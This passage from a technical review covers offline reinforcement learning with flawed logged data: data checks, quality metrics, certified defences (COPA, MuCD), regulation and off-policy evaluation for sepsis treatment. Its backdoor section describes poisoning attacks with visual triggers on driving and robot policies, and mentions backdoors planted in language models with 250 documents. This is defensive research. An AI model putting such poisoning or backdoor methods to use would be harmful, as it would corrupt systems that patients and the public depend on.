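Small changes to 1% of the data removed most of behavioural cloning's reward here, which is surprising because random noise barely affected it in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. If other groups can reproduce this, which records an attacker changes matters far more than how many.

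The "small" changes could still be large relative to the numbers they altered, because each change only had to stay below 5% of the largest number in the state or action. In a hospital record with a platelet count of 200 and a lactate level of 2, the limit would be 10, so the lactate could rise to almost 12. This matters less when all the measurements have a similar scale.

The researchers also altered 5% of the data and ran GradCon, a widely used anomaly detector. It flagged about a quarter of the altered records, and more than 90% of its flags were false alarms. The study reported no results for other detectors.

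### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden response that a policy learns from altered data. The policy behaves normally until a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a mark on the road, appears in its input. The attacker must therefore influence both the training data and what the sensors later record, whereas an attack on live inputs needs no access to training.

*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) planted a backdoor in a policy that learned to drive a simulated racing car from demonstrations. Adding a small visual mark to 2.31% of the images taught the policy to associate the mark with accelerating. When the mark was present, the policy accelerated about 96% of the time, compared with 31% for a policy trained on clean data. Without the mark, it scored 839, almost the same as the clean policy's 841.

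An ordinary test drive would not reveal this backdoor. Comparing the recorded actions with what the driver did would not help either, because the researchers left every action unchanged.

The damage depends on when the trigger appears. Accelerating on a straight road may be harmless, but in a sharp bend it can send the car off the track. With 100 triggers at random moments, the average score fell only from 833 to 795. With up to 100 triggers at moments when one particular action seemed essential, it fell to about −4,700 (with a standard error of about 1,200). With a fainter mark, the same well-timed attack did less damage, lowering the score from 858 to 577.

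Attacks that succeed in simulation can be much weaker on a real machine. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors on TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that navigates with a camera and a laser scanner. An attacker can change the camera image with a mark on the floor but cannot control the laser readings, so the same mark produces a different combined input each time.

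Three earlier attacks succeeded in only 21% to 57% of trials on the robot. The weakest was the attack from *SleeperNets* (2024), which succeeded in 21.3% of trials with a budget of 5%. *SleeperNets* had reported better results than earlier attacks while altering less than 0.05% of the training data.

Huang and colleagues designed their own attack to tolerate the varying laser readings. It also altered 5% of the transitions and succeeded in 83.5% of trials. Without the trigger, the robot reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for a clean policy. Altering 15% of the transitions raised the attack's success rate only to 89.4% and lowered normal performance to 81.6%, which would make the attack easier to notice.

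This attack requires more access than editing a dataset, because the attacker also adds a separate training objective. It is therefore more likely to come from a dishonest supplier of trained policies than from someone who contributes data. The robot's policy learned by trial and error in a simulator, so the success rate may not carry over to policies trained on fixed datasets.

### Voting among separately trained policies

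A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a certain size can change the result by more than a stated amount. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, developed the first one for offline reinforcement learning. It works in three steps:

1. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory to one of, say, 50 groups. The rule uses only the contents of that trajectory, so changing one trajectory never moves another.
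2. The same algorithm trains a separate sub-policy on each group.
3. In each state, the sub-policies vote, and the combined policy takes the action with the most votes.

Adding or deleting a trajectory affects only one sub-policy. At worst, that sub-policy switches its vote from the winning action to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The number of changes that cannot alter the decision is therefore

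K = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

K can be one lower if ties go to the runner-up. Suppose 36 sub-policies vote to brake, 11 to keep the current speed and 3 to accelerate. Braking leads by 25 votes, so K is 12. After 12 changes, braking still wins by at least 24 votes to 23. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes because the old and new versions may belong to different groups. The guarantee therefore covers six replacements.

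By the same argument, if the data already contain up to 12 false additions, removing them would not change the decision. That decision may still be wrong, because the proof does not cover the quality of the original data.

Even if all 50 sub-policies agree, K is only 25, whether the dataset contains a thousand trajectories or a million. More groups allow a higher K but leave less data for each sub-policy, which is a particular problem for emergencies. If only 30 trajectories contain a certain emergency, at least 20 of the 50 sub-policies train without an example of it. Their votes may be little better than guesses, so the lead may be small in the situations where a guarantee matters most.

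To strengthen close decisions, Wu and colleagues also tried adding up the votes from several recent states. In their example, six sub-policies split 3–3 in the current state, so K is 0. Over the last seven states, one action leads by 36 votes to 6, and the decision can withstand two changes. Adding up votes helped in Freeway, a video game in which good actions tend to stay the same. In the game Breakout and in a highway-driving simulator, voting on the current state alone was often better. Adding up votes could also be dangerous in an emergency. If a pedestrian appeared, the votes from earlier states would favour keeping the current speed.

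COPA can also guarantee a minimum total reward by checking every sequence of actions that an attack could cause. This requires a fixed list of possible actions and an environment without chance events, so the guarantee doesn't extend to treating patients. The number of sequences grows very quickly with the number of steps. According to Liu and colleagues, the calculation covered only 400 of the usual 2,000 steps in Freeway and 75 of 600 in Breakout.

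### Adding noise during training

Liu and colleagues' defence, MuCD, does not have these restrictions. It uses differential privacy, which limits what a published result can reveal about any one person's data. At each training step, the algorithm limits how much a single transition or trajectory can influence the policy, then adds random noise. Two training runs on the same data therefore produce different policies, and altering a few records only slightly changes the probability of each possible policy.

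More precisely, for any set of possible policies,

probability with clean data ≤ e^ε × probability with altered data + δ

In this formula, ε measures how far the alterations can shift the probabilities, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' theory it was the corrupted fraction. The δ term is a small allowance for exceptions. Both ε and δ increase with the number of altered records.

The same inequality applies to the probability that a policy's return (its total reward) exceeds any given level. Adding up these probabilities over all levels from 0 to the highest possible return, b, gives the average return. The clean return is therefore at most e^ε times the poisoned return, plus b × δ, which means that

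poisoned return ≥ e^(−ε) × (clean return − b × δ)

Suppose the clean return is 100, b is 200, ε is 0.5 and δ is 0.001. The guaranteed return is 0.607 × (100 − 0.2), or about 60. In the simplest calculation, doubling the number of altered records doubles ε, which would lower the guarantee to about 37.

MuCD can also certify individual decisions. Liu and colleagues trained 50 policies with different random noise and calculated how many alterations it would take to change the most common action.

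MuCD's headline result is for Freeway, where it guaranteed a loss of at most 50% with up to 7.17% of the trajectories altered, compared with 0.008% for COPA. In Breakout, the figures were 2.05% and 0.0075%. These ratios are hard to interpret because COPA's guarantee covered a much shorter game, and its Freeway figure may come from a larger dataset, since 0.008% of the 976 trajectories in the Freeway dataset is less than one trajectory.

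Comparing individual decisions is fairer. The table gives results for policies trained with a deep Q-network. The noise level is the amount of random noise in training, and the last column gives the average number of trajectory changes that cannot alter a decision.

| Game | Defence | Average score on clean data | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | None | 20.1 | – |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
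| Freeway | MuCD, noise 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | MuCD, noise 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Breakout | None | 385.4 | – |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout | MuCD, noise 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | MuCD, noise 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |

At similar scores, MuCD tolerated almost six times as many changes as COPA in Freeway, but only slightly more in Breakout. Both defences lowered the clean score by 15% to 18% in these comparisons. Adding more noise strengthened the guarantees but lowered scores further. With another algorithm, C51, the highest noise level lowered the Breakout score by 74%.

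These guarantees rely on Rényi differential privacy, which tracks the privacy loss accumulated during training more tightly and leads to a different bound. With the simpler (ε, δ) version, MuCD tolerated an average of 0.7 trajectory changes in Freeway at noise level 2, far fewer than COPA.

Liu and colleagues also attacked policies for HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot. The defended policy scored 87.0 on clean data. Reversing the rewards in 10% of the trajectories lowered its score to 68.5, compared with a guaranteed minimum of 48.8. With 20% reversed, it scored 61.0, and the guaranteed minimum was 23.2. These simple attacks did not target the defence's weaknesses, so a more skilful attacker might push the score closer to the minimum.

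### What the guarantees leave uncovered

The 7% figure applies only if the alterations are confined to 7% of the trajectories, or about 70 in Freeway. According to Liu and colleagues, the guarantee for edits to stored records covers roughly ten times as many transitions as the trajectory guarantee covers trajectories. That would be about 700 of the 2 million transitions, or 0.035%. Zhou and colleagues altered 1% of their data and Kalra and colleagues 2.31%, so attacks of that size would exceed the guarantee if spread over many trajectories. COPA has the same weakness, because marking one image in every drive would count as altering every drive.

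A guaranteed minimum return also does not rule out a backdoor, because the return measures performance under normal conditions, which a good backdoor leaves unchanged. The guarantees for individual decisions do apply to inputs that contain the trigger, provided the attack is small enough.

MuCD's minimum applies to average performance over many training runs, but a hospital would normally use one trained policy, which could do worse than the average. Half the original performance would also be unsafe in medicine. If a sepsis policy achieved 94% survival, a guarantee of at most a 50% loss would allow survival to fall to 47%.

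*Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) does not assume a limit on the number of altered records, but it offers no such guarantee. It trains a classifier to distinguish a small set of human-checked trajectories from the rest of the data, then gives more weight in training to trajectories that resemble the checked ones. If the checked set contains no emergencies, the method may give real emergencies very little weight.

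### Corrupted preference data

Some policies are trained on rewards estimated from people's choices between pairs of trajectories, such as two drives. In the usual model, people choose a drive with a total reward of 3 over one with a total reward of 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. An attacker who reverses some of these choices distorts the estimated reward for every state, even those that do not appear in the altered comparisons.

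Nika and colleagues analysed this problem for several decision-makers who share an environment. Their methods estimate the rewards robustly and then allow for the remaining uncertainty when choosing policies. Because people never state the rewards directly, the paired trajectories must differ in varied ways, and the data must cover states and actions well. The harm grows in proportion to the number of decision-makers. The method with the strongest guarantee would take too long to run in practice, and a faster method gives a weaker guarantee. The researchers did not test any of the methods in experiments.

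### Are attacks a bigger problem than ordinary errors?

Poisoning experiments show what an attacker could do with access to the training data, but not how likely an attacker is to get that access. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) criticizes research on language models because most of the studies it reviews assume that attackers can insert or change training data. In practice, the data is valuable and its owners often check it carefully.

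Attackers can more easily reach data from the open internet. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public image dataset, for about $60. It also describes an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant backdoors in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number of documents mattered more than their share of the data, so adding clean data may not weaken an attack. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* mentions a real case in which someone added hate speech to a dataset of film reviews.

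These examples involve text and images. Outsiders would find it much harder to change hospital records or factory logs, although insiders could still do so. Public collections of robot demonstrations are more exposed because many groups contribute to them. Wu and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which companies worried more about poisoning than about other attacks on machine learning, but this isn't evidence that such attacks have occurred.

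Ordinary errors, by contrast, are certain to occur and often affect a large share of the data, as with the missing traffic-signal states in the Waymo dataset. They are probably the more urgent problem for a hospital that trains a policy on its own records.

Certified defences work whether or not an error is deliberate, so they also cover a few trajectories with mistyped doses. But if a ward with faulty monitors supplies 30% of a dataset, the errors far exceed the 7% that MuCD could tolerate in its best-known result. Attackers are a more serious concern for a developer who downloads demonstrations from strangers, especially if the robot will work in public places, where anyone could put a trigger in front of its camera.

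## How can a dataset be checked before training?

Certified defences tolerate only a small share of bad records, and repair methods can miss consistent errors, so it is worth finding as many errors as possible before training. Simple rules and expert review can find many of them. Other measures estimate how much a policy could learn from the data and assess whether patients who received different treatments are comparable.

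### Six checks on the records

The table lists the checks in a practical order, starting with automatic ones that take little effort, so that experts review only what remains. The examples are invented.

| Check | Can find | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges and units | A temperature of 98.6 in a column of degrees Celsius | A monitor that reads 10 mmHg too low |
| Consistency between values | A mean blood pressure above the systolic pressure | A fault that shifts all blood pressure values together |
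| Timestamp order | A dose given before the patient's admission | A dose that a nurse charted an hour late |
| Duplicates | The same drive uploaded twice | One infusion entered twice with different times |
| Commanded and recorded actions | A thruster that delivers half the commanded thrust | A wrong dose that only one system recorded |
| Expert review of sampled trajectories | Withdrawal of care that looks like ordinary dosing | Facts that nobody recorded |

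Developers should run these checks on the original readings, because averaging can hide errors. If a monitor records 11 readings of 78 and one false reading of 0 in an hour, a range check flags the 0, but the hourly average of 71.5 looks normal. Flagging an impossible value is also safer than capping it, because capping makes an impossible dose look plausible. *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler, 2021) mentions several programs, including Deequ and TFX, that let developers describe what the data should look like and test whether it matches.

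Consistency rules can also combine a state with an action. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and the literature to define four hazardous combinations for the AI Clinician. They counted how often these occurred in clinicians' decisions across 984,269 data points from MIMIC-III.

| Patient's condition | Hazardous action | Data points with this condition | Share with the hazardous action |
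|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| Mean pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low mean and central venous pressure | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Normal mean pressure, high central venous pressure and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37% |

Festor and colleagues wrote these rules to assess safety, but the same rules can be used to select records for review. In the first row, untreated low blood pressure could reflect a clinician's decision, a missing infusion record or a false reading. The researchers found that such patients tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, and suggested that clinicians may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. A false reading in a healthy patient would produce the same pattern, so reviewers need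 another source, such as the nurse's notes, to distinguish between these explanations.

Timestamps can also reveal mismatched clocks, for example when a car always slows down before its recorded braking. Late entries in medical charts are harder to find because the delay varies and each recorded time is plausible.

Duplicate records give some decisions extra weight in training. They also make test results look too good when the same patient appears in both the training and test data. Exact copies are easy to find, but two entries of 500 millilitres ten minutes apart could be one bag of fluid recorded twice or two separate bags.

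To check whether an action took place, researchers need two independent records of it, such as a doctor's order and the infusion pump's log. They can't make this comparison with the Waymo recordings when they calculate the actions from the car's movement.

Expert review is slow, so the choice of sample matters. If 1% of trajectories contain a serious error, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including one. If only 0.1% do, the chance is about 10%. Even if an expert finds no errors in 300 random trajectories, the true rate could be as high as 1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). A few bad records do the most harm when the action is rare, so reviewers should also sample rare actions and unusually high rewards, and take separate samples from each hospital or machine.

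Even a careful reviewer cannot recover information that was never recorded. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* describes how electronic records miss the fluid that patients lose unnoticed, for example through the skin and breath. A system may also recommend more fluid when a clinician can see that the patient already has too much.

### Trajectory quality and coverage

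A dataset can pass every check and still contain too little useful behaviour. Schweighofer and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed two measures of what a dataset offers. Trajectory quality (TQ) compares the average return in the dataset with the returns of a random policy and an expert policy:

TQ = (dataset average − random average) / (expert average − random average)

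State-action coverage (SACo) counts the different state-action pairs in the dataset and divides by the number in a reference dataset of the same size:

SACo = unique pairs in the dataset / unique pairs in the reference dataset

Their reference was everything that an online learner had recorded during its training, which they assumed to be the most varied data available.

Swazinna and colleagues, who work at Siemens, considered a company that has many datasets and too few engineers to try them all. Their first measure is the estimated relative return improvement (ERI), which compares the best recorded trajectory with the average:

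ERI = (highest return − average return) / average return

Returns must be positive for this to make sense, so datasets with negative returns need rescaling first.

An invented dataset of four insulin trajectories shows how the measures work. Each trajectory has three decisions. The state is the glucose level, and the action is a change in the infusion rate.

| Trajectory | State and action at each step | Return |
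|---|---|---|
| 1 | high, hold; high, hold; high, raise | 2 |
| 2 | high, raise; normal, hold; normal, hold | 4 |
| 3 | high, raise; normal, hold; low, lower | 4 |
| 4 | high, raise; normal, hold; normal, raise | 10 |

The average return is 5. If a random policy averages 1 and an expert averages 9, TQ is (5 − 1) / (9 − 1) = 0.5. The data contain five different state-action pairs and the reference dataset contains eight, so SACo is 5/8, or about 0.63. ERI is (10 − 5) / 5 = 1.

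Now suppose trajectory 4 contains two errors. Its true return was 4, and its last action was "hold".

| Measure | With the errors | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| TQ | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| SACo | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| ERI | 1.00 | 0.14 |

The faulty dataset looks better than the correct one on all three measures. A falsely high reward raises the best return, and a mistyped action can look like useful variety. Developers should therefore check the records before calculating these measures.

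The second Siemens measure, estimated action stochasticity (EAS), describes how much recorded actions vary in similar states. A neural network learns to predict the mean and standard deviation of the action from the state, and EAS is the average of the predicted standard deviations. A high value suggests the people or controllers tried different actions. In hospital data, however, EAS would also count variation as exploration when doctors were responding to differences in severity that the data doesn't record.

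### How well do these measures predict performance?

Schweighofer and colleagues created 150 datasets from six simple games and control tasks, using random, expert and mixed behaviour. They trained nine algorithms five times on each dataset, producing 6,750 policies. Behavioural cloning did well only on datasets with high trajectory quality (TQ), because it copies the behaviour in the data. Standard deep Q-networks needed high state-action coverage (SACo). Conservative Q-learning (CQL) and two other methods that keep the policy close to the data did well when either measure was high or both were moderate.

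The tasks had few possible actions and no chance events, unlike patient care. The researchers also scored each algorithm by the best policy it produced during training, which they identified by running the policies in the task, and a hospital cannot choose a policy that way.

In later studies, the importance of each measure depended on the algorithm and task. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) found that deep Q-networks needed varied data even when rewards were high, while CQL learned well from good trajectories regardless of coverage. In *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024), which deals with very large groups of decision-makers, coverage was strongly correlated with performance, and trajectory quality had a clear effect only at the extremes. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) found that coverage mattered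 more than quality in industrial scheduling, and attributed this partly to rewards that closely track the final goal at every step. Sepsis data usually have one reward at the end, so that result may not apply to them.

SACo also gives a useless state-action pair the same weight as an essential one. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* notes that coverage and quality together do not show whether the data contain enough examples around the states a good policy would visit. Chi and colleagues' coefficient C addresses this directly, but calculating it requires knowing the best policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) describes a related problem with random behaviour, which tries every action but only in the states it can reach. Random dosing, for example, would reveal little about patients who are recovering well.

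Swazinna and colleagues tested their measures on 28 public datasets, 16 from a simulated industrial plant and 12 from simulated robots. For each dataset, they calculated how much a trained policy improved on the average return in the data. They also combined the ERI and EAS rankings, giving ERI twice the weight. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the true improvement, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

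| Measure | Industrial plant | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| ERI | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| EAS | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Combined | 0.75 | 0.85 |

In Swazinna and colleagues' rankings, the top half of each group by the combined measure included 12 of the 14 datasets with the largest improvements. A simple estimate of the data's state-space coverage did not correlate with performance, and the researchers dropped it.

The correlations probably overstate how useful ERI is, because ERI and the true improvement are both fractions of the dataset's average return, and a low average raises both. The measures also predict improvement rather than safety. If one policy raises the return from 10 to 30 and another raises it from 80 to 90 in a different task with the same scale, the second policy performs far better despite its much smaller improvement.

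### Are differently treated patients comparable?

Covariates are the recorded facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and lactate. Covariate balance means that, after weighting, they have the same distribution among patients who received different treatments. A patient's usual weight is 1 divided by the probability that a similar patient would receive the same treatment. Researchers estimate this probability, called the propensity score, from the records.

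In the earlier example of confounding, 900 of 1,000 treated patients were severely ill, but only 100 of 1,000 untreated patients were. If severity is in the records, the estimated probability of treatment is 0.9 for the severely ill and 0.1 for the others. The 900 severely ill treated patients count as 900 / 0.9 = 1,000, and the 100 others count as 100 / 0.1 = 1,000. The same calculation for untreated patients, using the probability of not being treated, also gives 1,000 of each, so the two groups are balanced on severity.

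If severity is missing from the records, every patient in the example has an estimated probability of 0.5 and a weight of 2. The treated group is still much sicker, but every recorded variable looks balanced. Good balance is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a fair comparison.

*Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) describes the covariate balance check as a test for hidden confounding. However, the paper's argument relies on measuring the balance of all covariates, including the one missing from the propensity model, and a hospital cannot measure the balance of a variable it never recorded.

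They applied the check to the standard sepsis data from MIMIC-III, with four-hour windows, 25 dose combinations and up to 18 steps. For a sequence of treatments, the weight is

1 / (p₀ × p₁ × … × pₜ)

where each p is the estimated probability of the action taken at that step. If every action had a probability of 0.2, the weight would be 5 after one step, 125 after three and about 3.8 trillion after 18. The number of possible treatment sequences also grows, from 25 at the first step to 15,625 after three, so few patients share the same one.

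For each pair of treatment sequences and each covariate, Spear and colleagues calculated

|difference between the weighted means| / standard error of the difference

and compared the result with the same figure without weights. In the test data, weighting improved the typical balance only for the first two steps, which cover eight of up to 72 hours. At later steps, some calculations produced numbers too large for the computer to store.

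The data also failed to meet a conventional limit of 0.25. This is weak evidence of imbalance, because the limit comes from studies that divide by a standard deviation. A difference divided by its standard error averages about 0.8 in absolute value even between perfectly balanced groups. The comparison with unweighted data is more informative, though it also becomes unreliable as the weights grow.

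Restricting the actions to five fluid levels extended the improvement in the test data from two steps to four. Also cutting the trajectories to five steps extended it to all five. The propensity model was more accurate with fewer actions, which may explain part of this gain.

In the sepsis data, two common ways of controlling extreme weights gave the false impression that balance had improved throughout the trajectory. Clipping caps the weights. With a cap of 100 and probabilities of 0.2, every patient has the same weight from the third step onwards, so the comparison is unweighted. The Hájek method divides by the average weight, so when only one patient has followed a given sequence, that patient's weight cancels out, with a similar result.

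Spear and colleagues conclude that either the sepsis studies have a serious risk of bias or the existing measures cannot assess such long sequences. Their results do not show which, but in either case researchers cannot cite this check as evidence that long sepsis trajectories are free of confounding.

### Datasheets and safety cases

A datasheet is a standard document that describes why and how people collected a dataset, what it contains, how they processed it and what uses it suits. For logged decisions, it should also cover the choices that turn records into transitions:

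- who or what made the decisions, and when staff, guidelines or controller software changed
- what counts as a decision, including decisions to change nothing
- the length of each time step, and which observations precede each action
- whether the action is the one ordered, commanded or carried out
- how the reward is calculated and why each trajectory ends
- which values are measurements and which are estimates

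Readers can use a datasheet to see which claims about a dataset to test, but they cannot confirm those claims from the datasheet alone. A datasheet might have shortened the long dispute over the AI Clinician's excluded hospitals and missing values.

A safety case goes further by arguing, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes a method for machine learning with six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. If testing reveals a problem, developers return to an earlier stage. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) counts 34 pieces of safety evidence from applying the method to a system that brakes for pedestrians.

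AMLAS assesses whether data are relevant to the place of use, accurate, balanced and complete in their coverage of operating conditions (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, 2025). Because reinforcement learning policies learn by trial and error, Imrie and colleagues replaced the training, test and verification datasets with plans for generating experience when they adapted the method. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers cannot see it while they build the system.

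A trial of the method used a simulated delivery vehicle. The training plan placed the vehicle, goal, obstacle and unsafe zones at random. The verification team tested the policy from random positions and from positions close to the obstacle.

| Measure | Requirement | 500 random starts | 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.5 | 23.5 |
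| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The policy passed the general test but failed two requirements near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the data stage. The shortfall in reaching the goal could be due to chance, since the margin of error with 250 trials is about 6 percentage points. Average time in unsafe zones is a lenient measure because the original requirement applied to every journey.

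If a simulated dataset has too few training runs near an obstacle, developers can generate more. A hospital with a fixed set of records cannot generate more data, so its safety case may have to exclude patients whom the data cover poorly.

Festor and colleagues applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which learns from such records. They added a 30-point penalty for each of the four actions they classed as hazardous and retrained the policy. Clinicians had chosen a hazardous action in 2.2% of data points, while the retrained policy recommended one in 1.9%. This is useful evidence about known hazards, but they extracted the data in the same way as for the original system, so an error in the records could affect both the policy and the count of hazardous actions.

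### What regulators ask of training data

*Article 10* of the EU AI Act sets data requirements for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's text, as amended in July 2026, requires datasets to suit the system's purpose, adequately represent the people and conditions it is meant for, and be as complete and "free of errors" as possible. Developers must document where the data came from, how they prepared it and what they assume it measures. They must also look for gaps and for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. This is relevant to reinforcement learning because a policy's actions affect the next state.

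These requirements do not yet apply. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the requirements are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. A dosing policy sold as a medical device would normally fall under the later date. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly intended to have technical standards and guidelines ready first.

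In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, its draft recommendations for AI in medical devices. According to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*, the draft covers how developers collect, clean, annotate and store data, how representative the data are, and whether test data are independent. FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* adds that developers should provide this information for both training and test data. The draft is non-binding and labeled "Not for implementation", and the final version is on the B-list, the lower-priority group of FDA's planned guidance.

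The FDA finalised its guidance on change control plans in August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). These plans let a manufacturer describe future changes to an AI device, which could include retraining a policy after the developer corrects faulty records.

The AI Act and the FDA draft both fit labelled data best. An explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* page, refers to datasets "including the labels", and under the FDA draft developers are asked how they determined the "clinical reference standard (ground truth)". A collection of X-rays can have correct diagnoses attached, but a log of doses contains only what clinicians did and what followed. The table shows how the meaning of common requirements changes for such logs.

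| Requirement | Labelled X-rays | Logged doses |
|---|---|---|
| Free of errors | Each image has the right diagnosis | The log contains the dose actually given, even if it was a poor choice |
| Representative | The images resemble those of future patients | The data also include enough of the actions that a new policy might choose |
| Complete | Every relevant type of case appears | The results of untried actions are always missing |
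| Ground truth | Experts can agree on a diagnosis | Nobody knows what a different dose would have done |

Deleting every poor decision from a log to make it error-free would remove evidence about which treatments fail. If the data matched ordinary practice exactly, it might contain too few examples of a better treatment that doctors rarely use.

The performance measures in the FDA draft have a similar problem, since examples such as sensitivity and specificity require a correct answer for each case. The draft's advice to compare results across hospitals and types of data collection equipment applies better to reinforcement learning. If the monitors in one ward read 10 mmHg too low, a comparison between wards could reveal the difference even though each reading looks normal.

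## Can a policy's value be estimated from flawed records?

Because untested doses could harm patients, researchers usually judge a new dosing policy by off-policy evaluation, which uses the records of patients treated by clinicians to estimate how the policy would have performed. Each record contains only the outcome of the treatment the patient received, so any estimate for another treatment must come from patients whose records look similar. If those records are wrong or incomplete, the estimate can contain the same error as the policy.

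### Weighted importance sampling

Importance sampling relies on patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy. It multiplies one ratio for each step to give each patient a weight:

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / μ(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / μ(a₂|s₂)] × …

Here π is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action, and μ is the probability that the clinicians would choose it. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) then averages the patients' total rewards, G, using these weights:

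estimated value = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … )

In the invented example below, four patients each have two treatment decisions. The new policy recommends one action at each decision, so π is 1 if the recorded action matches that recommendation and 0 if not.

| Patient | Clinicians' probabilities for the two actions | Matches the policy | Weight | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 and 0.5 | Both times | 4 | 100 |
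| B | 0.5 and 0.5 | Both times | 4 | 100 |
| C | 0.5 and 0.2 | Both times | 10 | 0 |
| D | 0.8 and 0.5 | Once | 0 | 100 |

The estimate is 800 / 18, or about 44. Patient C has the largest weight because clinicians rarely chose the treatment C received. If C's recorded death was a coding error, the correct estimate would be 100.

The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted patients would give an estimate of similar precision:

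effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 18² / 132, or about 2.5. It would equal the number of patients if they all had the same weight, and it would be close to 1 if one patient had nearly all the weight.

The share of patients whose recorded treatment matches the policy at every step falls quickly as trajectories get longer. If clinicians choose the policy's action half the time, independently at each step, the chance of a match throughout 14 steps is 0.5¹⁴, or 1 in 16,384. The AI Clinician's trajectories averaged 14.4 steps, so at that rate only about five of its 79,073 test admissions would match throughout. With 90% agreement at each step, 23% would match.

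Data errors can greatly change the weights. Suppose clinicians give the maximum vasopressor dose in some state with probability 0.01, and the new policy recommends it. If a nurse gives an ordinary dose but charts the maximum by mistake, that step multiplies the patient's weight by 100 instead of 0.

Researchers often limit extreme weights. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) mixes a 5% chance of a random action into the clinicians' estimated policy, which keeps μ away from zero. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) caps the ratios and repeats the analysis without the cap. These limits stabilize an estimate but can bias it. *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions*, a review of research on heart pumps,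 recommends reporting the effective sample size with every estimate.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) also learns from patients whose treatment differed from the policy. It trains a new Q-function, repeatedly moving the estimate for each recorded state and action towards

r + γ × [sum over a′ of π(a′|s′) × Q(s′, a′)]

FQE averages the Q-values in the next state, weighting each action by how often the new policy would choose it, whereas Q-learning uses the highest Q-value. If the policy chooses an action worth 90 with probability 0.8 and one worth 40 with probability 0.2, FQE uses 80 and Q-learning uses 90. FQE then estimates the policy's value as its average Q-value in the patients' first states.

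Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) does not take a maximum over actions, so it avoids one cause of overestimation. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) compared it with reading a policy's value directly from the Q-function that produced the policy. In about 450 training runs on stroke data, the direct reading gave estimates 5 to 131 times as large as FQE's. FQE must still estimate values for actions that clinicians rarely or never took, and errors in the estimates for later states spread to earlier ones.

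*Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* reports both estimators and two others. One of these runs the policy in a model fitted to the records, and the other, a doubly robust estimator, combines importance sampling with FQE. Comparing several estimates can reveal instability. The thesis *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* compared three training methods using WIS and FQE and found considerable variability and overlapping confidence intervals, so the data could not establish which policy was best.

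### Why the estimators can agree on a wrong answer

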